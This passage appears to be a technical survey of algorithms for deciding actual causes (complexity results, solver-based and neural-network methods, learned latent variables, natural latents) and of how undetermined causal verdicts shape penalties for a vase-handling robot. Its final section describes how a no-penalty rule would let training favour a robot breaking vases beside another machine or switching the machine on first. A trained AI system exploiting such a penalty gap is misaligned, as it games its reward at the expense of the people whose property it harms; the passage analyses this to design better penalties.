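Several research groups have written programs that calculate, from a model and a recorded case, whether one event caused another. In the earlier example, the robot pushed a vase with force Z₁ = 1, the second machine added Z₂ = 0.1, and the vase fell because the total was at least 0.5.

1. Infer the context. The machine's equation is Z₂ := N − 0.9·Z₁, so its setting must have been N = 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.
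2. Choose a candidate cause and an alternative value. Here the candidate is the robot's push, and the alternative is Z₁ = 0.
3. Search for a contingency. If we hold nothing fixed, the machine's force rises to 1 and the vase still falls. If we hold it at 0.1, the vase stays up, so the search has found a witness.
4. Check minimality. A single variable passes automatically. The two pushes together would fail, because the robot's push is enough by itself.

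If the third step had found nothing, the program would have needed to try every other contingency and alternative value before concluding that the robot was not a cause. A search for all the causes of an outcome can change each variable, hold it at its actual value or let it follow its equation. This gives 3ⁿ combinations for n yes-or-no variables, or about 3.5 billion for 20 variables. If each variable has k possible values, there are (k + 1)ⁿ combinations. With continuous variables, the number of combinations is infinite, so the search cannot try them all.

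### Why the search is hard

Halpern proved that deciding whether a single variable's value is an actual cause is NP-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems in the class NP. For problems in this class, a computer can quickly check a proposed answer (here, a witness) but may take very long to find one.

The proof starts from a logical formula φ with variables X₁, …, X_n and asks whether any assignment of true and false makes φ true. It then builds this causal model:

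X₀ := U
X_i := X₀ for i = 1, …, n
Y := 1 if X₀ = 1 and φ is true, otherwise 0

In the context U = 0, every variable is 0. To show that X₀ = 0 caused Y = 0, we set X₀ to 1 and hold some of the other X_i at 0, while the rest change to 1 with X₀. The variables we hold at 0 correspond to the ones assigned false in the formula φ, so X₀ = 0 is a cause exactly when some assignment makes φ true. A fast method for finding actual causes in every model would therefore also quickly determine whether any such formula can be made true, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

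A candidate cause with several variables must also be minimal, so the program has to check that no smaller part of it has a witness. Halpern proved that the whole problem is then D₁ᴾ-complete. Problems in this class combine an NP question with a co-NP question, for which a counterexample is easy to verify.

Causes are harder to compute under earlier versions of the definition. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues (2014), in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality*, proved that deciding causality under the 2005 version is D₂ᴾ-complete, one level higher than under the later definition. The 2005 version's extra sufficiency condition can make even checking a proposed witness slow.

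### Handing the search to a solver

These results describe the worst case, and many real models are easier. Ibrahim and Pretschner turned the search into an optimisation problem that standard solvers can handle. Instead of trying contingencies one by one, they describe the alternative scenario with four constraints:

- The outcome does not happen.
- The context is the same as in the actual case.
- Each variable outside the candidate cause either follows its equation or keeps its actual value.
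- Each variable in the candidate cause may take either value.

The third constraint makes the solver find the contingency, the set of variables that keep their actual values when their equations would change them. The solver also minimises the number of candidate variables that change. In the bottle example, with both throws as the candidate, it finds a scenario in which Billy throws, Suzy doesn't, and neither stone hits. Only Suzy's throw changes, so the solver reduces the pair to her throw.

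A second version looks for the scenario in which as many variables as possible follow their equations, and it needs no candidate. In the bottle example, it returned Suzy's hit rather than her throw, although the throw would have scored equally well.

Ibrahim and Pretschner tested 37 models with yes-or-no variables and known equations, including a 95-variable model of a 2002 aircraft accident and models of how employees could steal a company's encryption key. Both solvers completed all 224 checks of candidate causes on the larger models, taking at most about 100 seconds per check. Finding a cause without being given a candidate was slower. The program answered 63 of 67 such queries on large models, taking 63 seconds on a model with 8,207 variables but 1,400 seconds on a more complex model with about 6,600.

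*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) removed the need for equations. Its program only has to test whether the outcome still happens after a given change, using a simulator or a physical system. It keeps the changes that come closest to preventing the outcome and builds on them. Someone has to design the measure of closeness for each problem. Variables can have more than two values, but the values must be discrete.

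A latent world model could in principle answer such queries. But this search can miss causes, so an empty result would not show that the robot wasn't a cause. The method also handles random models by sampling each one repeatedly. If every sample draws fresh noise, the answer describes an average over contexts rather than the case in question.

### Causes of a neural network's prediction

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) studies outcomes that a trained network computes from yes-or-no features. A given causal model describes how the features affect one another.

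In the running example, a bank's network gives a loan applicant a default risk of 0.66, above the threshold of 0.5. The applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cash flow, but no unsecured exposure and no guarantor. Removing the high expenses lowers the risk to 0.41, so they are a but-for cause. Removing the negative cash flow alone does not bring the risk below 0.5, because the equations imply that the applicant would then have unsecured exposure. If we also hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, which is none, the risk drops below 0.5, so the negative cash flow is also an actual cause.

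Their algorithm, CausEx_BaB, rules out many contingencies at once. For each candidate cause, it works as follows:

1. Mark every other variable as undecided, meaning that it may be held fixed or follow its equation. Give it a range that covers both possibilities.
2. Pass these ranges through the equations and then through the network. This gives a range that is certain to contain the network's output under every contingency still open.
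3. If the whole range is above the threshold, none of these contingencies works, and the algorithm discards them all. If the whole range is below it, the candidate has a witness.
4. Otherwise, pick an undecided variable and repeat the process twice, once with it held fixed and once with it following its equation.

The algorithm tries small candidates first and skips any that contain a cause it has already found, which ensures minimality. Strobel and colleagues prove that it returns every actual cause and nothing else. (They describe the modified definition as D₂ᴾ-complete, but that result concerns the 2005 version.)

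The tests used randomly generated causal models and trained networks, with a limit of 180 seconds per run. CausEx_BaB finished every run with up to 28 variables, and its median time at that size was 34.5 seconds. Exhaustive search reached 20 variables, and Reyd and colleagues' method reached 12. Ibrahim and Pretschner's approach timed out on one run with only six variables. That approach had handled thousands of variables before, but here it had to find every minimal cause and encode a neural network as constraints. Finding every cause matters because 69% of the runs that CausEx_BaB completed had more than one.

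The case study used the US food-assistance programme SNAP. The researchers took the causal model from the eligibility regulations and trained a network on 30,639 household records to predict which cases contained an error. The network was only slightly better than always guessing the more common answer (62.8% against 60.3%), but a weak predictor can still be used to test the algorithm. The network flagged 11 distinct household profiles, and CausEx_BaB found all the causes for each in a median of 4.6 seconds.

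Strobel and colleagues also removed the arrows between the features and ran the search again. The median number of causes per profile rose from 23 to 50. When they restored the equations, 15% of the causes from the arrowless model no longer removed the flag. On the random models, the arrowless version found only a third of the true minimal causes. Verdicts about causes can therefore depend heavily on the equations even when the variables stay the same. However, this comparison does not measure indeterminacy, because the arrowless model treats related features as independent and so does not fit the data as well as the original.

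The choice of variables in the SNAP model is also questionable. The model includes "has an elderly or disabled member" and its negation as separate variables, so a contingency can hold one fixed while the other changes. Halpern and Hitchcock's rule against logically related variables would exclude this pair. Strobel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the causes they find are features that nobody could change directly.

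Handling continuous inputs remains future work. The search would no longer be finite, and it would require specifying which changes to allow and what counts as minimal.

### Functional actual causes

*Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (Chuck, Vaidyanathan et al., 2024) works with continuous variables but changes the definition of an actual cause, because the usual definitions count too many things as causes. Suppose a robot at position 49 pushes a block from 50 to 52 while an obstacle sits far behind them at 20. Under those definitions, the obstacle's position is an actual cause of the block's movement, because the block would not have moved if the obstacle had been directly in front of it. The same is true of every other object that could have been in the way.

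One method divides the possible states into regions and specifies which variables the outcome depends on in each. Only those variables can be functional actual causes in that region. The method chooses the regions by multiplying the number of states in each by the number of variables specified for it, and minimizing the sum of these products.

In a small example, a mover advances one step unless an obstacle occupies the next position, which happens in two of the 12 states. The number of relevant objects, summed over all states, is 12 × 2 = 24 if both objects are treated as relevant everywhere, and 10 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 14 if the obstacle is treated as relevant only where it blocks the mover. The second total is lower, so the obstacle is a cause only in those two states.

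For larger problems, an algorithm called JACI trains two networks on recorded states and outcomes. One network, h, selects variables for each state s, and the other, f, predicts the outcome y from the selected variables alone. JACI minimises

|h(s)| + β · ‖f(s, h(s)) − y‖

where |h(s)| is the number of selected variables and β sets the weight of the prediction error. JACI needs no structural equations, but the loss alone cannot distinguish a cause from another variable that predicts the outcome equally well. If a robot always moved its arm in proportion to the bump, JACI could select either one.

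Chuck and colleagues compared JACI with three other methods. The first selects the variables a learned predictor is most sensitive to, and the second selects those that receive the most attention inside a network. The third replaces one variable at a time with random values and checks whether the prediction varies. The table shows the percentage of errors in identifying causes in four of the nine test settings.

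| Environment | JACI | Sensitivity | Attention | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| random vectors, one possible cause | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
| random vectors, chain of three variables | 9.3 | 46 | 46 | 47 |
| pushing a block among obstacles | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| simplified Breakout game | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

JACI had the lowest average error in every setting, although it needed tuning to avoid selecting all the variables or none. In the last two environments, the correct answers came from the simulator's record of which objects interacted, so the scores do not measure how often JACI agrees with Halpern's definition. For example, a robot that touches a falling vase has interacted with it but has not necessarily caused the fall.

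The causes JACI selects also depend on the choice of variables. Suppose the vase's displacement depends on the bump but not on the robot's arm. If the variables are the bump and the arm, JACI should select only the bump. If they are the rotated pair Z₁ and Z₂, predicting the displacement requires both. Each contains some of the arm's movement, so the result could not rule out the arm as a cause.

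### Learned variables remain untested

None of these methods was tested on variables that a network had learned for itself.

| Method | Variables | Source of the equations | Continuous values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and Pretschner | given, yes or no | given | not supported |
| Reyd and colleagues | given, discrete | given, or replaced by queries to a simulator or physical system | not supported without rounding |
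| Strobel and colleagues | given, yes or no | given for the inputs; a trained network computes the outcome | only in the network's output, with a threshold |
| Chuck and colleagues | given, such as object positions | none; a predictor learned from observations takes their place | supported |

The closest work on learned variables compares outcomes without searching for contingencies. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) save the full state of a simulator and run it forward twice with the same random numbers, once with an action and once with a reference action (usually doing nothing). They then train a world model to predict the difference between the two runs' encodings. Training LeWorldModel this way reduced its error in predicted effects by 28% compared with training on the same runs without comparing them. The comparison corresponds to the but-for test, so it would miss a robot's action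 as a cause if that action pre-empted another cause. Resani and Shi state that they do not recover causal variables or graphs from pixels.

One experiment shows why accurate predictions are not enough to identify the variable that an action changes directly. Researchers trained a model to choose this variable in a synthetic system with known variables. The model chose an irrelevant variable in every test case, even when it was also trained to predict the action's effects. Its accuracy rose to 99.95% when it was trained on which variable responded first. Yet the model with the lowest errors in predicting outcomes and effects did not represent where the action entered the system.

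*Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) reports a related failure in planning. The learned latent space did not align with the variables the actions targeted, and treating actions as interventions on that space made the results worse.

The size of learned models is another obstacle. The version of LeWorldModel that Resani and Shi used has 192 latent coordinates. Even for a single recorded command and a single predicted frame, we could hold any subset of these coordinates fixed, which gives 2¹⁹² contingencies, or about 6 × 10⁵⁷. A good solver would not need to try them all, but the largest models on which CausEx_BaB finished every unrestricted search had 28 yes-or-no variables.

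Researchers could measure whether actual-cause verdicts over learned variables are determinate by training several world models on the same data, checking that they fit equally well, and comparing their verdicts on the same recorded cases. None of the works discussed here did this, and their claims about determinacy rest on theory.

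## Ways to make a verdict determinate

When models that fit the data equally well give different verdicts on whether the robot broke the vase, a designer can gather data that rule some of them out, ask a question that has the same answer in all of them, or report the different verdicts. Each option has drawbacks, some of which appear only when the verdict is used to calculate a penalty.

### Labelling a rotated representation

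Where the theorem that Klindt and colleagues proved applies, the encoding is h(z) = Qz, and only the rotation or reflection Q is unknown. Labels can determine it. Suppose someone measures all n true latents in n scenes. If the matrix S has these states as its columns and H has their encodings, then H = QS and

Q = H S⁻¹

The n states only have to be linearly independent. If the measurements are noisy, the designer needs more scenes and fits Q by least squares.

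Identifying a single variable takes fewer measurements. The bump is U = q · h(z) for some list q of n numbers, so measuring the bump in n scenes is enough to find q, provided the scenes' encodings are linearly independent.

The robot's log already contains such labels for the arm. In the bumped table example, the arm's movement equals the command a, so fitting the command to the encodings finds the arm's direction in latent space. With only two latents, the bump must lie along the perpendicular direction, so the log alone determines the angle. With more latents, the others may still be rotated among themselves, but none of them responds to the command. Holding them fixed therefore can't create a witness against the robot, and the verdict is that the robot is not to blame. The robot was blamed under the rotated model only because nobody had used the log to find the arm's direction.

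This works only if the encoding is a rotation of the true latents, and it was not for Reacher under a trained policy. When it isn't, a fitted label can pick up whatever accompanies the variable in the data. *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees* (Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane, 2025) gives the example of a network that learns "cow" partly from mountains because its photographs come from Switzerland. Similarly, if the robot usually moves its arm when people lean on the table, the fitted arm variable could partly encode the bump.

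According to *Complete or Sparse* (2026), a network trained to classify its inputs recovers the latents that matter for the classes only up to linear mixing, so training on class labels is different from labelling the latents themselves.

### Naming variables that are already separate

Zheng and colleagues' method, DSReg, can remove the rotation without labels if the latents affect different parts of the observation. Once the coordinates are separate, labels are needed only to identify which one is, say, a cup's position and to convert its values to centimetres.

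Fokkema and colleagues worked out how many labels this takes. For each named variable, their method fits a regression on all the latents, with a penalty that favours using only one of them, and then chooses the one-to-one matching with the largest total weight. The number of labels that guarantees a correct matching grows only with the logarithm of the number of latents. Their bound for a 95% chance of matching every variable correctly is about 2,500 labels for 10 latents and 4,500 for 1,000, assuming a linear relation, noise of a tenth of each variable's standard deviation, and correlations between latents below about 0.036.

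The theorem never applies to variables with correlations above about 0.07, which would exclude an arm and the vase it pushes. In experiments, the method tolerated higher correlations and usually needed fewer labels. The table shows the share of variables the method matched wrongly with a linear fit, and how well the matched latents predicted the true variables (R²).

| Encoder and data | 10 labels | 20 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | R² with 10,000 |
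|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, synthetic time series | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| iVAE, synthetic time series | 56% | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0% | 0.28 |
| CITRIS, rendered images | 49% | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0.44 |

In the second row, the method eventually names every variable correctly, but the latents explain little of the variables' variance. Replacing the linear fit with a neural network raised R² to only 0.31 in that row, and to 0.65 for CITRIS. Reaching a verdict that depends on whether the bump reached 0.8 requires an accurate value as well as the right name.

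### Recovering only the variables that matter

In *Learning Interpretable Concepts*, Rajendran, Buchholz and colleagues (2024) try to recover concepts rather than the whole latent state. They define a concept as a direction in latent space, and its value in a scene as the scene's position along that direction. The learner receives an ordinary dataset and several filtered ones, such as one containing only the scenes in which the bump seemed to have a strength of about 1.

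If the filter makes Gaussian errors of size σ, selecting scenes with an apparent strength of b multiplies their density by exp(−(b − U)²/2σ²), up to a constant. Comparing a filter at b = 1 with one at b = 0.5 gives

log(density at b = 1 / density at b = 0.5) = U/(2σ²) + constant

The data determine the left side for every image. Any other model of the same form must match the left side with a linear function of its own version of the bump. That version therefore equals U up to scale and shift, however the model encodes the rest of the scene.

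To recover n concepts, n + 2 datasets are usually enough, provided that the concepts are linearly independent and that, for every ordered pair of concepts, some dataset filters for the first but not the second. Rajendran and colleagues give the example of a scene with 1,000 latents of which only five matter. About seven datasets are enough to recover those five, instead of the roughly 1,000 needed to recover every latent. In simulations with four concepts, eight latents and a non-linear mixing function, the recovered values had an R² of 0.94 and an MCC of 0.87.

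They also used the idea to steer a language model towards truthful answers, which raised its accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 25.7% to 29.5%. They assumed that the model already represents truth as a direction, so this experiment does not test the theorem.

A designer could use this method to recover the bump, the arm and the vase's displacement, and then judge causes in a model that contains only those variables. But filtering does not involve intervening on the variables, so the equations between them have to come from elsewhere. Someone must also choose which variables to recover. If they omit the second machine's force, the model cannot show that the robot pre-empted the machine.

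Designed interventions can replace labels, but recording which intervention was made is not enough. *Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (2025) studies labelled perturbations that each shift a Gaussian latent state by a fixed amount. Even with sufficiently diverse perturbations, the representation is identifiable only up to a rotation or reflection, because we can rotate the states and the shifts together. The designer also has to know that an action changed only the vase. Jørgensen and colleagues showed that she cannot learn this by checking whether the model predicted the results.

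### Asking only about recorded variables

Models that differ only by a transformation of their latents give the same answer when asked whether a recorded action was a but-for cause of a labelled outcome. Asking only about but-for causes adds no false positives, because every but-for cause is an actual cause, but it misses causes that had a backup, since the outcome would have happened without them.

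Suppose robot A pushes a vase off a shelf, and robot B is programmed to push it if A does not. The variables A and B indicate whether each robot pushes, so B := 1 − A, and the vase falls if either does.

| Change | Held at its actual value | B pushes | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | no | falls |
| A does not push | nothing | yes | falls |
| A does not push | B = 0 | no | stays up |

Under the but-for test, A's push is not a cause, even though A was the only robot that touched the vase. B's command is in the log, however, so we can hold it at its actual value without knowing what any latent means. Every model that correctly predicts the outcome of each combination of commands contains the last row, so A's push is a cause in all of them. The designer can therefore allow contingencies that use only recorded variables and still get a determinate positive verdict. But she will miss backups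 that no log contains, such as a person who was about to lean on the shelf.

Recording the time of the fall can identify the arm as a cause even when something else would have knocked the vase off later, but it also counts failed rescues as causes. If the arm knocks the vase off at 3.1 seconds and a bump would have done so at 3.4, the event "the vase fell at 3.1 seconds" depends on the arm. If a robot grabs at a toppling vase and only delays its fall from 3.1 to 3.4 seconds, the event "the vase fell at 3.4 seconds" also depends on the robot, so the designer would be penalising a failed rescue.

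### Allowing "undetermined" as a verdict

If the models that fit the data and the stated assumptions still disagree, the designer can report the verdict as "undetermined" and use "cause" and "not a cause" only for determinate verdicts.

In the bumped table example, a rotation by angle t can lower the represented bump by ½|sin 2t|. So if every angle is admissible, the verdict is "undetermined" for bumps from 0.8 up to 1.3 and "not a cause" for stronger ones. The designer can work this out without knowing the true angle, because she gets the same set of models whichever of them she starts from.

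Labels shrink the undetermined range. The table assumes that bump strengths follow a standard Gaussian and counts falls that happened while a was 1.

| Admissible angles | Bumps with an undetermined verdict | Share of falls |
|---|---|---|
| all | 0.8 to 1.3 | 54% |
| within 10° of the truth | 0.8 to 0.97 | 22% |
| within 5° | 0.8 to 0.89 | 11% |
| within 1° | 0.8 to 0.82 | 2% |

Adding an assumption can only remove models from the set. This can make an undetermined verdict determinate, and a verdict that is already determinate stays that way. But if the assumption is false, it may remove the true model, and the remaining models may agree on a wrong verdict.

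The share of models in which the robot counts as a cause is a poor substitute for the verdict "undetermined", because it depends on how we weight the models. For a bump of strength 1, that share was 74% when we treated all angles as equally likely. It is 60% if we instead treat all values of ½|sin 2t| between 0 and ½ as equally likely, because the robot counts as a cause when the value exceeds 0.2. With general linear mixing, there may also be no natural range of values to use. In the earlier model with Z₁ := E_U + k·a, the robot counts as a cause when k is above 0.2 or below −0.2. That is 80% of the values between −1 and 1, but 98% of those between −10 and 10.

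A share of angles can be treated as a probability only if there is a reason for how the angles are weighted. Knowing how training selects an angle would not provide that reason. If random initialisation made all angles equally likely, 74% of retrained networks would yield a verdict against the robot, but that figure would describe only the networks and would not change the fact that the robot's arm had no effect on the vase.

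For a similar reason, agreement among retrained networks is weak evidence that a verdict is determinate. If the angles learned by ten networks were independent and evenly spread, the networks would almost never all clear the robot for a bump of strength 1. But networks with the same architecture, data and training objective may all learn the same wrong variables. On the tray that carries a vase and a cup, a learner that is trained only on pushes and minimises the number of arrows will always choose the rotated coordinates s and d. Disagreement is more informative, because two models that fit equally well but give opposite verdicts show that the verdict is undetermined. A designer should therefore search for a model that disagrees, as Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman did for counterfactuals, rather than just retrain with new random seeds.

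### Latent variables that translate between models

Some latent variables appear in every model of a certain kind. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different latents. Each agent's latents must account for all the dependence between X₁ and X₂. Alice wants to be sure that her latent Λ is a function of Bob's, whichever latents he uses. Wentworth and Lorell proved that she can be sure exactly when Λ meets two conditions:

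- **Mediation.** X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- **Redundancy.** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

They call such a variable a natural latent. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent for two distant regions of the gas, since you can determine the temperature from either region and their detailed states are otherwise unrelated.

To show that the conditions are sufficient, we write Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given Bob's latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. Independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so Bob's latent leaves only one possible value for Λ. Redundancy is necessary because the rules allow Bob to use X₁ itself as his latent, in which case Alice's latent must be a function of X₁. By the same argument, it must also be a function of X₂.

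The result also holds approximately. If X₁ and X₂ each leave at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ, and Bob's latent mediates exactly, then his latent leaves at most 2ε bits of uncertainty about Λ. In Wentworth and Lorell's example, Λ is the median of 1,000 flips of a coin with unknown bias, and a second batch of 1,000 flips leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about it. The coin's bias must then leave at most about 0.12 bits.

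A designer could use the theorem to find anchors. Suppose two vibration sensors on the table share no information except the strength of the bump, and each measures it almost exactly. Any model that explains why their readings agree must then contain the bump's strength, at least approximately. Nobody has to label the strength or intervene on it.

However, the result depends on the choice of sensors. If two cameras both show the bump and the arm, the natural latent is the pair (U, a), but the rotated pair (Z₁, Z₂) meets both conditions equally well. An exact natural latent may also not exist. If Gaussian readings from two sensors have a correlation of 0.9, no non-constant function of one reading always equals a function of the other, and a constant does not explain the correlation.

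Wentworth and Lorell's examples are mostly stable quantities, such as a temperature or the bias of a die. But a verdict about pre-emption can depend on something brief and local, such as how hard the second machine pushed at one moment. If only one sensor registers that force, the force does not meet the redundancy condition.

Even a perfect translation does not determine the verdict. In the rotated model, the bump is (Z₁ − Z₂)/√2, a function of that model's latents, as the theorem guarantees. But the robot is still to blame under that model, because we can hold Z₂ fixed while the command changes. The theorem concerns a single probability distribution, and a verdict also depends on what happens under interventions.

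The theorem requires the two agents to make identical predictions about X₁ and X₂, which two trained networks rarely do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, a post from the same research programme, identifies merely approximate agreement as a potential weakness. A weaker, "stochastic" kind of natural latent is relatively easy to look for in data, according to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. That post also claimed that whenever a stochastic natural latent exists, so does one of the stronger, deterministic kind, but an update to the post announcing the 2025 paper, also called *Natural Latents*, withdrew the proof.

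### Penalties for undetermined verdicts

A training penalty has to be a number, so the designer must decide what penalty to apply when the verdict is "undetermined". Suppose the robot receives a penalty of c for each vase it caused to break.

**Applying the full penalty.** In the bumped table example, the robot never causes a fall, so every penalty is a mistake. If all angles are admissible, a movement of size 1 coincides with an undetermined fall in 11.5% of scenes, for an average penalty of 0.115c. A movement of size 0.2 narrows the undetermined range to bumps between 0.8 and 0.9 and reduces the average penalty to 0.028c. Training would therefore favour small movements, or none, near tables that people might bump.

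**Applying no penalty.** This is right for the bumped table but wrong for the robot that pushes a vase alongside the second machine. The robot's push is a real cause, but mixing with a parent leaves the verdict undetermined, so the robot can break vases without penalty whenever the machine is running. If breaking a vase saves time, training would favour breaking it beside the machine, or switching the machine on first.

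**Charging a fraction.** The designer can choose what fraction x of the full charge c to apply without assigning probabilities to the models. Let A be the harm of charging c to a robot that was not a cause, and B the harm of charging nothing to one that was. If harm is proportional to the error, charging xc does a harm of xA if the robot was not a cause and (1 − x)B if it was. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, which gives x = B/(A + B). If a missed cause is three times as harmful as a false charge, the robot is charged 0.75c. This limits the worst harm in a single case, but the robot is still charged for harmless movements and still charged less than c beside the machine.

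The designer can also reduce the number of undetermined verdicts. In the bumped table example, labels that fix the angle to within 5 degrees would reduce the average false charge for a movement of size 1 from 0.115c to about 0.024c, even if she charges the full penalty for every undetermined fall.
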